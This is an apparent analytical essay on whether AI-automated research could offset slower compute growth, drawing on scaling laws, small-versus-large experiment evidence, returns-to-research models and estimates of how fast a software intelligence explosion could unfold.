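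These conditions also assume that better software gives a company more researchers but no more experiments. If doubling software efficiency also halved the compute each experiment needs, the same chips could support twice as many researchers and twice as many experiments. The ceiling would then double too, and progress would keep accelerating whenever r was above 1, whatever the elasticity. Davidson relies on this argument, which fails if useful experiments have to grow along with frontier training runs.

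## Whether small experiments can replace large ones

Which of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates is more accurate also depends on whether useful experiments must grow with frontier runs. If small runs reliably predict what will work in large ones, a company rarely needs experiments near frontier scale.

Suppose a company spends $10^{27}$ FLOP a year on experiments and carries out one frontier run a year. Growth in its compute slows, but it protects the frontier run, which grows from $10^{26}$ to $10^{27}$ FLOP over a few years while the experiment budget stays the same. (The company's total compute has to grow only about 1.8x for this to happen.) The number of experiments it can afford depends on how large a useful one has to be:

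| Size of a useful experiment | Experiments a year at first | After the frontier run has grown tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the frontier run | 100 | 10 |
| A hundredth of the frontier run | 1,000 | 100 |
| $10^{24}$ FLOP at first, then growing with the square root of the frontier run | 1,000 | 316 |
| Always $10^{22}$ FLOP | 100,000 | 100,000 |

AI companies test most ideas in small runs, then retest the promising ones in progressively larger runs, dropping ideas at each stage. The better small runs predict the results of large ones, the fewer expensive tests companies need.

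### How small runs predict large ones

Researchers make these predictions with scaling laws, formulas that they fit to a series of small runs. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published an influential set in 2020, and Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised it in 2022. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give the revised law as

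$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}},$$

where $L$ is the loss (the model's error in predicting text), $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the error that would remain however large the model, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about $1.2 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, and the formula gives a loss of 2.58. Training one with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens takes almost 5,000 times as much compute, and the formula gives a loss of 1.94.

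A 1% error in predicted loss could hide many individual improvements, because loss falls so slowly with compute. By the same formula, lowering a loss of 1.94 by 1% takes about 1.7 times as much compute, and most of the individual improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested were worth less than a factor of 2 in compute. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by training two models of the same size, one with the change and one without, so that errors common to both cancel out. They then repeat the comparison with larger and larger models to see whether the gain grows or shrinks.

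Each comparison is fair only if both models have suitable settings. The most important setting is usually the learning rate, which controls how much training changes the parameters at each step, and its best value depends on the size of the model. Gundlach and colleagues tried eight learning rates at each of 11 small sizes, using 5% of the usual amount of data. They fitted a curve to the best values and used it to set the learning rate in their main experiments. This takes much less computing power than searching for the best settings at every size.

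Kaplan's original law shows that an extrapolation can fail badly. Under this law, most additional compute should go to larger models and little to more data. With $10^{23}$ FLOP, it implies a model of about 220 billion parameters trained on 75 billion tokens, while Hoffmann's law implies about 15 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens. According to a formula in Gundlach and colleagues' paper, a developer who followed Kaplan's law would have used about 1.2 times as much compute as necessary at $10^{20}$ FLOP, a difference that is hard to notice, but about 7 times as much at $10^{23}$.

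Later researchers attributed Kaplan's error partly to the small size of the models. They also found that Kaplan's method left some parameters out of the count and gave every run the same warm-up (an initial period in which the learning rate rises). More careful work at small scale might have caught both faults. This supports a suggestion by Chan and colleagues that further research could improve extrapolation. If it did, automated researchers could save compute by predicting large runs more accurately from small ones.

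### Improvements that work better at scale

Even a careful small test can mislead if an improvement helps more in large runs than in small ones. Gundlach and colleagues looked for such improvements by measuring how much compute different methods needed to reach the same loss. They replaced components of a small modern transformer, such as the method for adjusting parameters or the way the model encodes word order, with older versions. Together, the modern components and the switch from the older LSTM design cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have given a factor of 21.7, so combining the results of separate small tests can greatly overstate the total gain.

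They then trained models of about 1.6 to 29 million parameters. According to their fits, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. The benefit of most of the newer components did not grow with scale. Removing several of them at once made the transformer less efficient by about the same factor at every size.

Extrapolating to the $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP of a notable model in 2023 gives a total efficiency gain of about 3,360x over the LSTM. The switch to the transformer accounts for 352x, Hoffmann's correction for 3.7x, and all the other changes included in the estimate for only 2.6x. The first two, whose value depends on scale, make up 88% of the gain in logarithmic terms. At $10^{16}$ FLOP, the total gain might be only about 20x.

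Growing compute can therefore look like steady software progress. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever larger models that all use the same design. The models' efficiency appears to improve by about 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but not at all when compared with an ordinary transformer.

The exact figures are uncertain because the experiments were so small. If the difference between the two designs' slopes were 25% smaller or larger, the total would be 485x or 35,860x, even with the measured result at $10^{16}$ FLOP held fixed. As a partial check, Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of the transformer's advantage at the scale of 2017 can be compared with earlier ones. Their estimate is 77x, and two earlier estimates were 60x and 20–50x, so their extrapolation over that shorter distance is plausible but may be several times too high. Few researchers have tried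 to train large LSTMs well, and better settings might narrow the gap.

Some other improvements may depend on scale more than Gundlach and colleagues assumed. They assumed a constant 2x gain from mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two papers that estimate larger gains, 7x at $10^{22}$ FLOP in one and 20x at $10^{20}$ FLOP in the other. The papers disagree about the size of the gain, but both found that it grows with compute.

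A test on small models would have picked out the transformer, though it would have underestimated its value, because the transformer was already about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM in tiny runs. Hoffmann's correction was harder to spot, since it was worth only about 1.2x at $10^{20}$ FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues also raise the possibility that some methods make small models worse and large ones better, in which case a company that tested ideas only on small models would discard them.

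Small experiments can also overstate how much an idea will help a large model. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han trained models that combined methods and public datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025. At $10^{19}$ FLOP, the newest data gave a 12x efficiency gain over the oldest, while the newest methods gave 3.7x. Much of the gain from data came from better filtering, which may matter less for large models because they have room to learn from poor text as well as good. Heavily filtered data also runs out sooner, so a large model would have to train on the same text many times. Forethought cites a paper which found that with enough compute, it is best not to filter at all.

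Some problems hardly appear in small runs. Patel and Han point out that much of the research on model design has made larger runs possible, for example by preventing training from becoming unstable or running out of memory. If a small model already trains smoothly, testing such a fix on it gives little evidence of whether the fix works.

Forethought thinks that dependence on scale could make a software intelligence explosion less or more likely. It could be less likely because past software progress depended more on growing compute than it seemed to. But if new methods become useful at each scale, a company whose compute stops growing at a very high level may have barely begun to explore what works at that scale. Automated researchers could then find many improvements that did not help earlier, smaller models. Finding these improvements would probably require large experiments, however, so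 they would help least when compute for experiments is scarce.

### Innovations that were cheap to find

Many important ideas in AI took very little compute to develop. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 innovations used to pretrain two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and used the paper that introduced each one to estimate how much compute it took to develop. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about $4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, which a single H100 could now perform in little more than a day. Researchers could have developed about half of the 36 innovations with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019.

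A quarter of the innovations took almost no computation to test. Several of these perform the same calculation more efficiently, so researchers can check, without training a model, that the answer is unchanged. Some still require many chips for a short time. Testing ZeRO, a method for dividing a model's training across chips, took a negligible number of operations but required hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

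Barnett's list doesn't establish that a company could make rapid progress with small experiments, because it contains only ideas that developers adopted in finished models. It leaves out ideas that looked promising in small tests but failed at scale, so it can't be used to estimate how often that happens. Suppose 1,000 ideas look promising in small tests and 20 of them also help in a frontier run. A list like Barnett's would include those 20 as discoveries that took little compute, although the company may have needed hundreds of larger tests to separate them from the other 980.

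Barnett acknowledges much of this. His estimates leave out failed experiments, earlier work that an idea built on, later papers that tested it on larger models, and anything that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic developed and kept secret. He notes that his figures therefore underestimate the compute researchers used, but could still overestimate what they needed, because researchers with fewer chips would have been more careful.

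His data also give a rough idea of how quickly experiments have grown in size. Among innovations that took a significant amount of compute, the amount rose about 2.5x a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4), while frontier runs grew 4–5x a year. At those rates, experiments become about four times as large when frontier runs become ten times as large. The company in the earlier example, which began with 1,000 experiments a year, would end up with about 250, slightly fewer than if the size of experiments grew with the square root of the size of the frontier run.

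This suggests that neither extreme in the table is right. But it is weak evidence about what experiments require, since researchers may have run larger ones because they had more chips. It also covers only the initial experiments, not the later tests that decide whether an idea goes into a frontier run.

### Reinforcement learning and training agents

Most of this evidence concerns pretraining, but Patel and Han note that many of the gains of the last two years came from reinforcement learning. Testing a change to the reinforcement learning can take a lot of compute even on a small model.

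Experiments on how to train agents become slower and more expensive as agents learn to do longer tasks. Suppose researchers want to test a new way of rewarding an agent, and training takes 100 rounds, each with 64 attempts at an hour-long task. The attempts within a round can run at the same time, but each round can start only after the previous one ends. The test takes 6,400 machine-hours and at least 100 hours from start to finish. If the task lasts ten hours instead, the test takes 64,000 machine-hours and about six weeks.

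Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, describe a problem in training agents to do AI research. One set of chips can generate text for many attempts at once, but each attempt needs its own machine to run the agent's code. As attempts get longer, running the code becomes most of the cost of training. Their solution is a world model, which predicts what the code would do so that nobody has to run it. Agents they trained, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, outperformed openly available agents with 48 and 120 billion on tests held back from training. Predicting results instead of running code could make many experiments much cheaper, as long as the predictions are accurate. They may be least accurate for new methods, whose results the world model has never seen.

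Small models can also be poor for testing reinforcement learning. A model learns from its successes, so it has to succeed sometimes. If a small model solves a task once in 10,000 attempts, a round of 64 attempts has less than a 1% chance of producing even one success. If a larger model solves it once in ten, at least one of the 64 attempts will almost certainly succeed. A better training method could therefore look useless on the small model but work well on the large one. Forethought says several studies found that reinforcement learning stops improving small models much sooner than large ones, but that nobody has measured how the efficiency of reinforcement learning changes with compute.

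However, researchers can run each of these experiments on a model the company already has, changing only the later stages of training. A company with a frontier model can therefore test a new reward or set of tasks on the model it wants to improve, without extrapolating from a smaller one.

AI agents have already done research using small experiments. In *Athanor* (2026), agents developed a method for further training a model that had only been pretrained. Over 500 computing jobs, they brought it to the level of the developer's own instruction-following version. They mostly recombined known methods, settled on one approach early, and rarely checked whether their training data was correct. Much of that data came from stronger models, so the agents' small experiments benefited from the compute that other developers had used to build those models.

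### What agents' discoveries have done in larger runs

Two recent studies tested whether improvements that agents found in small pretraining runs also helped in longer or larger ones.

The agents in *AutoData* (2026) looked for better ways to select pretraining data, testing each idea on a small GPT-2 model and revising it according to the result. After a few hundred steps, their methods beat ones designed by people, and the advantage carried over to models of several other sizes. This is some evidence that small experiments can replace large ones, but Patel and Han expect gains from data selection to shrink in large models, so the advantage may not hold at the frontier.

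In *Auto-Research Arena*, Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra improve a small language model in nine ways, such as using fewer parameters, less training data or less memory. Each experiment trained a model for at most ten minutes on one chip. The agents made 32 kinds of discovery, some similar to ideas human researchers were already pursuing. For example, agents trying to use fewer parameters reused the same layers several times, then learned to adjust how much each pass changed the result.

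Chen and colleagues then gave these discoveries to a new search, which could combine and modify them to make the best possible model. They trained the resulting model for an hour. Its training loss was 2.544, compared with 2.617 for the original design with the same amount of compute. It also did better on text held back from training. The improvements therefore still worked in a run six times as long and with a different goal, since the agents had originally been trying to save resources.

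The new model was about the same size as the original, so the experiment didn't test whether the improvements would help a larger one. Each ten-minute run of the original design took about $10^{17}$ FLOP, and a frontier run now takes about $10^{27}$, or ten billion times as much. The hour-long run used less than ten times as much as a ten-minute run.

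## How much faster research must go to offset slower compute growth

Suppose training compute has been growing 5x a year and software efficiency 3x, so effective compute has been growing 15x a year. If growth in compute falls to 1.5x a year, software efficiency has to grow 10x a year to keep the total at 15x. Research would then have to go about 2.1 times as fast, because software efficiency growing 3x a year takes about 2.1 years to grow 10x.

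### The break-even speedup

The same calculation works for any growth rates. Growth factors multiply, so it is easier to use their logarithms, which add. Let $g_{\text{old}}$ and $g_{\text{new}}$ be the natural logarithms of compute's yearly growth before and after the slowdown, and $g_{\text{software}}$ the logarithm of software's yearly growth before any speedup. The speedup that exactly makes up for the slowdown is

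$$s = \frac{g_{\text{old}} + g_{\text{software}} - g_{\text{new}}}{g_{\text{software}}}.$$

In the example, $s = (1.61 + 1.10 - 0.41)/1.10 \approx 2.1$.

The answer depends on how fast software is improving now, which is uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham, Cheryl Wu and seven other economists, lists estimates of 3x a year for pretraining alone, and of 3.5x and 10x for model development as a whole. The estimate that Chan and colleagues use, a doubling every 4.5 months, comes to about 6.3x. The table shows the break-even speedup for each, if compute has been growing 5x a year:

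| Software progress before the slowdown | Compute growth falls to 3x | Compute growth falls to 1.5x | Compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x a year | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 3.5x a year | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 6.3x a year | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 10x a year | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |

These are illustrations, since nobody knows how much compute growth will slow. The required speedup is smaller when software is already improving quickly, because compute then accounts for less of the total progress.

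The table assumes that software progress doesn't depend on growing compute. If scarcer experiments halved the underlying pace of software progress, every speedup in the table would double. For example, if software had been improving 3x a year and compute growth fell to 1.5x a year, the break-even speedup would be 4.2.

An appendix to the economists' paper describes a more extreme case, in which no speedup would be enough. Let $A$ be the quality of a company's algorithms and $T$ its training compute, and suppose that its models' capability is $\min(A, T) \times T$. Once $A$ reaches $T$, better algorithms don't help until the company has more compute. The economists use this case to illustrate algorithms that work best at large scale. They also suggest that researchers may have found so many such algorithms because compute was growing, in which case a slowdown might lead researchers to look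 for other kinds.

METR's assessment of Anthropic gives a rough idea of how large these speedups are. If overall progress has doubled since October 2025 and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, then at the growth rates in the opening example, software progress is about 2.3 times as fast as it would be without AI. That is slightly above the break-even speedup of 2.1 but well below 4.2. If METR is right and the speedup applies beyond well-specified tasks, partial automation may already be enough to offset a severe slowdown in compute growth, but only if software progress doesn't depend much on experiments growing in scale.

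### Why a single jump in speed fades

The speedup has to last as long as the slowdown. In the opening example, software has to improve 100,000-fold over five years, compared with about 240-fold at its old pace.

Suppose a company's research effort jumps once, by just enough to improve software 10x a year instead of 3x, and then grows at its old rate. The faster pace makes the remaining improvements harder to find, so progress slows back towards 3x a year. If each doubling of software efficiency halves the rate of progress from the same effort, half of the extra speed is gone in about four months. If each doubling cuts that rate by only 16%, losing half of the extra speed takes about 17 months.

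Progress can also fade because AI is good at only some parts of the work. If AI systems can improve only one of two training processes that use equal amounts of compute, Amdahl's law means they can at most halve the total compute needed. Some parts also have a natural limit. If a program already runs at 50% of a chip's top speed, research can at most double its speed. Cunningham, Wu and colleagues expect such differences to cause "growth spurts", which end when the parts that AI can't improve become the main obstacle.

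To offset a slowdown for many years, research effort therefore has to grow faster than it used to. Companies can't hire several times as many researchers every year indefinitely, but automated researchers might supply that growth, because more efficient software lets the same chips run more of them.

### What the returns to research effort have to be

Economists usually analyse this with a model by Charles Jones, in which software efficiency $A$ improves at the rate

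$$\dot{A} \propto F^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta},$$

where $F$ is research effort. The exponent $\lambda$ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work, and $\beta$ is larger the faster improvements get harder to find. The returns to research effort, r, are $\lambda/\beta$. If r is 1.5, doubling all the research effort ever spent on software doubles its efficiency one and a half times, making it about 2.8 times as efficient.

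Imagine that AI systems do all the research and that research needs nothing except researchers. Each doubling of efficiency then doubles the workforce. Whether that is enough to keep up the pace depends on r. With $\lambda = 0.3$, for example:

- If r is 0.5, the pace falls by 19% each time efficiency doubles, so progress gradually fades.
- If r is 1, the larger workforce exactly makes up for the harder problems, and the pace stays the same.
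- If r is 2.5, the pace rises by 13% each time efficiency doubles, so progress accelerates.

Ho and Whitfill estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, measuring research effort by the number of published papers. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, with wide uncertainty. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed in this range and nothing else held research back, AI progress would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half of full automation.

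But better software adds researchers without adding experiments. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute makes up about two-thirds of research spending. If it also contributes two-thirds of research effort, the number to compare with 1 is r divided by three. Their central estimates then fall to between 0.4 and 0.6, and progress on a fixed stock of chips would fade.

They also tried measuring research effort directly, using OpenAI's compute spending and staff numbers since late 2022. Compute spending grew about 3.7x a year, staff 2.3x, and software efficiency 3x. With compute weighted at two-thirds, these rates give an r of about 0.96 before the adjustment and 0.3 after it.

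Under the same weights, a compute slowdown could indeed halve the pace of software progress. If growth in experiment compute fell from 3.7x to 1.5x a year and the number of staff grew as before, research effort would grow about half as fast on a logarithmic scale. Without help from AI, software progress would eventually slow in the same proportion. The break-even speedup of 4.2 is therefore not especially pessimistic.

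A slowdown is less severe than a fixed stock of chips, however, because the automated workforce and its experiments would each still grow 1.5x a year from new chips alone. The next table shows how fast software would eventually improve in that case under Jones's model, after any initial jump has faded. Software would have to improve 10x a year to maintain the old overall pace.

| Returns to research effort (r) | Software progress if labour is half of research effort | Software progress if labour is a third |
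|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.3x a year | 1.8x a year |
| 1.2 | 3.4x a year | 2.3x a year |
| 1.5 | 11x a year | 3.4x a year |
| 1.9 | Over a millionfold a year | 8x a year |

If labour is half of research effort, an r of about 1.5 is enough to offset the slowdown permanently, but progress that keeps accelerating without new chips requires an r above 2. If labour is a third, the two thresholds are about 2 and 3. With Ho and Whitfill's weights, none of their central estimates is high enough for a permanent offset, though 1.9 comes close. The millionfold figure illustrates how sensitive the model becomes near the threshold for runaway growth, and is not a prediction.

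The table also assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1, which the data in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* neither confirm nor rule out. And it assumes that better software doesn't reduce the compute each experiment needs. If it does, lower values of r would be enough.

Ho and Whitfill have little confidence in any of these estimates. Counting papers on language leaves out ideas from other fields, such as the residual connection, which came from computer vision. Counting only the companies' own staff and chips leaves out academic research effort, which has probably grown more slowly, so including it would raise r. Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of software progress, so they had to assume it was constant. Jones designed his model for whole economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year, rather than for a thousandfold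 increase.

They think experiments would now teach more than further analysis of old data, and propose three kinds:

- Researchers could measure how much software progress comes from better data. If most of it does, a software intelligence explosion becomes less likely.
- Companies could give research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much each team discovers.
- Researchers could test whether improvements found in small training runs also work in large ones.

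Patel and Han ran an experiment of the first kind when they compared old and new datasets, and they attributed more of the gain to data than to methods. The other two kinds are harder for outsiders to run because testing an idea at frontier scale requires a frontier company's chips.

### How strong the feedback loop is now

A company doesn't have to wait for full automation to find out whether AI progress is starting to sustain itself. Cunningham, Wu and colleagues define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues without any growth in outside inputs, such as human staff or training compute. In their model, this happens when the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

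$$\text{returns to research} \times \text{effect of capability on research effort} \times \text{effect of efficiency on capability} > 1.$$

They calculate the returns to research by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by that of research effort. They estimate that both triple each year, so the returns equal 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which efficiency has an effect of about 6.5. Each additional point on the index therefore has to make research at least $1/6.5$, or about 15%, more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to raise Anthropic's research productivity by at least that much.

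To estimate the actual gain, the economists compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. Studies at the time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain from Claude Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point. This is below the threshold, even though the economists think the staff's figure is very likely too high.

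They say the gain per point is probably increasing, since going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Two of them call the calibration "very loose" in a METR research note. OpenAI reports that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months, so research effort may be growing much faster than 3x a year. That would make the returns to research lower than 1 unless software progress has also sped up.

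Naam used the same economists' model to claim that the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak. A single assumption could explain much of the gap between his estimate and the more optimistic 9% figure, which treats a fourfold gain in staff productivity as a fourfold gain in research effort. If labour is only a third of research effort, effort grows by a factor of $4^{1/3}$, or about 1.6, and the figure falls to 3% a point. The loop would then be about five times too weak, at the optimistic end of Naam's range.

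Both estimates are older than METR's assessment of Anthropic. If AI has made the company's software progress 2.3 times as fast, and this gain also came over 16 points, each point added about 5%. The loop would then have about a third of the strength it needs to sustain itself, which is more than Naam thinks but less than the economists estimate. This conversion is rough, partly because Anthropic's newest models probably score more than 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which would lower the figure. The figure would be higher if researchers duplicate one another's work, because effort must then have grown more than 2.3-fold to produce that speedup.

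A twofold pace doesn't show that the acceleration is self-sustaining, because Anthropic's compute and staff were growing throughout. Under those conditions, even a weak feedback loop can speed up progress a lot. Suppose each improvement from people and new chips leads to a second improvement half as large as the first, then a third one a quarter as large as the first, and so on. The total is twice the original improvement, but it would shrink if people and new chips contributed less. A compute slowdown would reduce their contribution, so a company with such a loop would lose some of its speedup when it needed a larger one to offset the slowdown.

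### How many years of progress could fit into one

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, assumes that AI research is fully automated and the stock of chips is fixed. As in Forethought's interviews with five researchers, each employee is replaced by 30 AI copies that think 30 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would then produce more than three years' worth of AI progress in under a year, and about a 20% chance that they would produce more than ten years' worth.

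They measure this against the recent pace of overall progress, half of which they attribute to software. Without new chips, software would therefore have to improve 6 times as fast on average to produce three years' worth of progress in one year, and 20 times as fast to produce ten years' worth. To maintain the recent pace, it would have to improve twice as fast. Their range for the initial speedup from full automation is 2 to 32, with a median of 8, so in their model full automation nearly always offsets even a complete stop in compute growth at first.

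Davidson and Houlden chose a cautious median of 8, lower than several other methods gave, partly because earlier AI systems would already have made many of the easiest improvements. The direct answers in those interviews imply a speedup of 10x, and the separate estimates for particular savings imply 28x. Asking researchers how much they would slow down with a tenth of their compute gives 21x, and a simple economic model gives 15x.

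Whether the speedup would then grow or fade depends on r. Their r already allows for fixed experiment compute, so progress accelerates whenever it is above 1. They start from data on computer vision and make a series of adjustments:

| Step | r after this step |
|---|---|
| Doublings of training efficiency for each doubling of researchers | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes automated researchers more capable | 2.8 |
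| Fine-tuning, prompting and better tools add further gains | 4 |
| Experiment compute stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware to find new methods for | 1.7 |
| Improvements become harder to find before full automation arrives | 1.2 |

Davidson and Houlden reduce the value only from 4 to 3 to account for the lack of new experiment compute, whereas Ho and Whitfill divide by three. Davidson and Houlden argue that companies haven't been able to run more near-frontier experiments as their compute grew, because frontier runs grew too, so losing that growth would have little effect. If they had divided by three at this step and kept the other adjustments in proportion, their final value would be about 0.5, and progress would fade instead of accelerating. Much of the disagreement about a software intelligence explosion is therefore about how large this reduction should be.

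Even at their median r of 1.2, progress would speed up only until training efficiency had improved by a few orders of magnitude. They assume that r falls steadily to zero as software approaches its maximum possible efficiency, which they guess is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude beyond the first fully automated systems. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say they don't put much faith in the specific numbers.

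Forecasters who were not told to assume full automation gave lower odds of a large acceleration. According to Cunningham, Wu and colleagues, METR asked experts and superforecasters in August 2025 how likely it was that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029. The median answer was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters.

### Training time and the length of each cycle

Long training runs limit how often a company can turn its discoveries into a better model, which is a much bigger problem for runaway growth than for offsetting a slowdown. A company that produced a new model every three months could improve its software 10x in a year by making each one about 1.8 times as efficient as the last. Forethought assumes that effective compute has recently grown 10x a year. To fit ten years of progress at that rate into one year, the company would have to make each model more than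 300 times as efficient as the last.

Companies can shorten their training runs by giving up some of the gains from better software. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model, a company can either train a better model in the same time or an equally good one in half the time. Davidson and Houlden tested a version of their model of AI progress in which training time has to halve whenever the pace of progress doubles. In a typical case, software efficiency doubles five times before the pace does, so the company uses about one doubling in six to shorten runs. Adding this requirement barely changed their results. But if progress became eight times as fast, a three-month run would have to finish in about eleven days, and it is unclear whether developers could shorten runs that much without making the models worse.

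In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) examines what happens if there is a limit to how short what he calls the generation time can get. This is the time AI systems take to produce improved successors, including training. He uses an old example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers double the speed of computers and therefore do the next round of work twice as fast. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, so the researchers would complete infinitely many doublings in four years.

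If no cycle can take less than three months, the doublings take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, and every later one also takes 3 months. Speed then grows 16-fold a year, but the growth rate stops rising. Ord shows that, however large the improvement in each cycle, growth can't reach infinity in a finite time unless the cycle time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. He thinks cycle times are very unlikely to shrink this way, because some steps in building a better AI system will always take a minimum amount of time.

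He considers it plausible that an intelligence explosion would instead go through three phases. Growth would accelerate while AI systems took over the work and shortened the cycle, then continue at a fast but steady rate, and finally level off as the remaining improvements ran out. During the steady phase, faster research could fully offset a compute slowdown even though progress was no longer accelerating.

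Ord also warns against inferring too much from a short record. If a measure of AI capability grew 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, it would be growing faster than exponentially, but even if this pattern continued, it would not reach infinity in a finite time. He suggests requiring companies to report their generation times, which would show whether they are getting shorter.

### Adding research on chips

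A software loop that is too weak to sustain itself alone might still keep going in combination with other feedback loops. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, discusses what could happen if AI improves other technologies and the production of goods and services, as well as its own successors. The underlying theory treats fields of research as a network in which progress in one field can speed up another. For example, better chips can run more automated researchers, which can then improve both software and chips.

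Cunningham, Wu and colleagues use this theory to add economic loops, such as the flywheel of revenue and compute, to their own model. Under their assumptions, the strengths of the loops add up, and progress accelerates by itself if the total is above 1. A software loop with a strength of 0.6 would fade alone, but together with economic loops worth 0.5 it would pass the threshold. (These two numbers are only an illustration, because nobody has good estimates for the economic loops.)

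Tasks that AI can't do would slow each loop, but perhaps not for long enough to stop the acceleration. According to Chan and colleagues, Davidson and his co-authors found that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause an intelligence explosion despite these tasks.

These slower loops address a compute slowdown differently, by making compute itself grow faster again. They could help well before the total strength reached 1. If AI research on chips and AI revenue raised compute growth from 1.5x to 2.2x a year, the break-even speedup in the opening example would fall from 2.1 to about 1.7.
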